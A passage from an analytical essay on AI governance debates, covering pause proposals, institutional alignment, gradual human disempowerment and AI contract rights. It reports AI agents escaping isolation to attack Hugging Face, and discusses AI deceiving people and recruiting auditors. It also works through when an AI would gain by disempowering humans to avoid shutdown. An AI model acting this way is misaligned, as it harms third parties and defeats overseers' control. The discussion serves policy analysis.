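Amodei still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that a pause would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country, since the argument about authoritarian states would not apply to it.

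### Who benefits from the warnings

Some critics think AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence, even when it sounds critical of their work. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan argued that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves seem indispensable. In his view, when a company claims to be saving humanity, ordinary regulation looks trivial and people pay less attention to existing harms, such as algorithms that dictate a warehouse worker's movements. He adds that a forecast of AGI in five to twenty years is near enough to attract investment but distant enough to postpone accountability.

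O'Sullivan cites the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit.

A claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote, and Sanders and Casar use the same concept to threaten the companies' staff with prison. Since O'Sullivan wrote, AI agents have attacked a real company, so the danger of losing control is less hypothetical than he suggests.

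His suspicion is more useful for judging what companies do. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, praised Amodei's second essay but said that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than its chief executive's essays. One can therefore take the warnings seriously and still not want the companies to write the rules.

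### Institutions that check one another

On the embedded view, safety depends on the relationships between people and AI systems. Evans and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment, which keeps AI systems acceptable through roles, rules and mutual checks as well as training. They want AI agents to have roles like those in a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what the judge, the attorneys and the jury are supposed to do, whoever they are.

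For example, a labour department's AI system could check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups, and a court's could check whether another branch of government's risk assessments respect the constitution. Evans and colleagues warn that without such systems, financial regulators will send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms. In their view, failure would be a concentration of intelligence that nobody else can check. In a good outcome, people and AI systems would become more capable together without any one of them being in charge, much as a city grows.

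Like the overseers in Tomašev and colleagues' market, these auditors add little if they share blind spots. Two systems that each miss 10% of illegal hiring decisions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they are copies that miss the same decisions.

The comparison with a courtroom also leaves out that judges are reliable partly because they risk losing their job, reputation and freedom if they take bribes. It is unclear which penalties, if any, would similarly deter an AI agent. Evans and colleagues want government systems to have values such as due process, but somebody has to train those values into them and test whether the training worked. So institutional alignment cannot replace the alignment of individual models, though it might limit the damage when a model is misaligned.

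Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks AI becomes dangerous when developers design it as something separate from people. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports on a November 2025 talk in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies and religions, a looser use of the word than Bostrom's. Weyl argued that digital systems separated from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful because they are not part of how people work.

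His example of a better design is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped the workers improve their own part of it. Since nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, managers had to guess which information mattered most. An AI company makes a similar guess when it decides which of its agents' actions people will see.

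The attack on Hugging Face partly supports Weyl, because the agents continued for days without anyone correcting them. But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents to protect everyone else, and the harm came from their escape. Weyl's argument therefore requires a connection that lets people correct a system, and many connections to the outside world do not.

Some people who expect superintelligence also want humans and AI to develop together. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that people cannot simply impose fixed values on a superintelligence. It proposes that people and AI shape their values jointly, that humans make the final decisions, and that AI systems be able to empathise with humans.

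Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a system that understands people well may also be better at deceiving them. This makes joint values hard to judge from the outside. If people came to share an AI system's values, it might have taught them something or manipulated them, and they could sincerely approve of the result either way.

### When institutions no longer need people

The embedded view is reassuring as long as people remain useful. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need them. A government needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to follow orders, and a company needs staff and customers. Workers and soldiers lose their bargaining power if AI replaces them, even if no official or machine intends to harm them.

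In the earlier example with 100 machines per person, human work produced only 0.5% of output. If pay matched output, a government that taxed all income at the same rate would get only 0.5% of its revenue from wages, so losing every worker's taxes would barely affect its budget.

In the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI might also enforce election results, so votes might not solve this problem. Democracies do look after pensioners, who no longer work, but pensioners' votes count because other people enforce the result of an election. Norway gets a great deal of money from oil and still serves its citizens well. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and people continued to run its courts, police and army.

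Another objection is that people with loyal, highly capable AI advisers would foresee the danger. They might, but each company could still profit from replacing its staff, even if every adviser warned that the overall result would be bad. To prevent that, people would have to act together while they still had enough influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend measuring human influence now and limiting AI's influence where it grows too large.

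People may also come to need one another less. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, based on a talk for a general audience, argues that AI will affect people most through superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well, eroding people's dependence on one another. For instance, someone who gets advice, entertainment and company from AI has less reason to compromise with a difficult neighbour. The two arguments reinforce each other, because people who rarely rely on others may struggle to organise when a government stops needing them.

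Needing other people less is not always a loss. Pensions made old people less dependent on their children, and many families still spend time together because they want to. Political cooperation might not survive as well, since most people don't attend meetings or join unions for pleasure.

As in Lo and Zhao's model, mutual dependence may protect people only temporarily, even in institutions they still formally control.

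### Trade with a population of machines

If the many-systems view is right, people will have to live alongside many AI systems more capable than themselves. The dangers are that these systems collude and that the economy leaves most people with nothing. In a good outcome, people would share the wealth and keep rights that the AI systems respect. Tomašev and colleagues' safeguards for markets of agents address collusion. To keep people from being left with nothing, governments could spread ownership of AI companies and data centres while people still earn enough from their work to buy a share.

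Hanson has argued that AI systems will have a reason to respect human property if they use the same laws to settle disputes among themselves. This is some protection, but many colonists enforced property rights among themselves while taking other people's land.

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein want to deliberately create a reason for humans and AI systems to cooperate. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. At present it cannot own anything, and people can switch it off whenever they like. It might therefore do best to disempower people before they act, and people might do best to switch it off first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from a long series of exchanges, which an attack would end.

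Suppose trade with people is worth 10 units a year to an AI system, and each year there is a 90% chance that trade will continue into the next. The expected value of all that trade is

10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

An attack that would bring 60 units is then not worthwhile. If AI progress halves the value of what people can offer, trade is worth only 50 units and the attack becomes worthwhile. The attack is also worthwhile if people's work is still worth 10 units a year but the chance that trade continues falls to 80%, perhaps because the system doubts that courts will enforce its contracts.

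Contract rights would thus work best while people had something valuable to sell and the law was reliable. But people may not always have something valuable to sell, because human work can lose nearly all its value as machine time becomes cheap, as in the earlier example of designs and reviews.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AI a reason to trade with people, but the property rights it includes could also speed up AI's independence, because systems that owned enough could pay for their own data centres.

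### A technology that may never exist

Evans and colleagues object that people who expect a single, all-powerful mind will adopt "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". If the technology never exists, such a policy would impose almost no burden unless it also restricted technologies that do. Most of the burden of the Sanders–Casar bill would come from its pause on systems that companies are already developing.

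The bill counts an AI as superintelligent if it surpasses human performance across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. The first test fits the charge fairly well, and it raises Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of how to add up uneven abilities. The second does not depend on any theory of a single mind, but a group of agents might be able to disempower people even if none of its members could do so alone. A court would then have to decide whether the group was one AI, which is a realistic question after the coordinated attack on Hugging Face.

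The charge applies much less to the pacing proposals. Companies already use AI in their research, and the proposed waiting periods would apply to any powerful model used to build a successor, whether it ran as one copy or a million. Embedded evaluators would examine the company's practices as well as its models. Evans and colleagues could support both policies because they would create the kind of outside check they want.

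### If the view behind a policy is false

| Policy | View that best supports it | Main cost if that view is false |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Successor view | Lost medical and economic progress, and an authority with power over the world's computing |
| Pacing | Successor view, in a milder form | Some of the same losses, on a smaller scale |
| Institutional alignment | Embedded view | Reliance on auditors that a superintelligence could deceive or recruit |
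| Contract and property rights | Many-systems view | A single dominant system could buy resources, or owners of ordinary AI tools could use them to avoid liability |

People can die if AI development is halted over a false alarm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. *AI as Normal Technology* also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies.

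Relying on institutional alignment when the successor view is true could cost everything, because there would be no chance to correct the mistake. This is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself justify every precaution. Let *q* be the probability that the successor view is right and leads to disaster, *r* the share of that danger a policy removes, *L* the loss from the disaster, and *C* the policy's cost. The policy is worthwhile on average if

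*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *q* is 5%, a halt removes half the danger, and pacing removes a tenth of the danger and does a tenth as much harm as a halt. Pacing is then worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 20 times as bad as a halt, and a halt is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 40 times as bad. Above 45 times, a halt is better than pacing. Most people would probably consider human extinction far more than 45 times as bad as a halt.

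The result also depends on whether a halt would work. If only careful countries obeyed it and less careful ones took the lead, *r* could be close to zero or negative, which is part of Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause. Supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing can therefore agree on how bad a disaster would be but disagree about what to do, because one side trusts an international treaty more than the other.

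Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend "low-regret" preparations that would make a later slowdown possible but do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. Embedded evaluators are a good candidate. They could warn believers in the successor view that a system was becoming dangerous, and would serve as one of the outside checks that proponents of the embedded view recommend. They would also reduce uncertainty, which *AI as Normal Technology* considers an important aim of policy. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.
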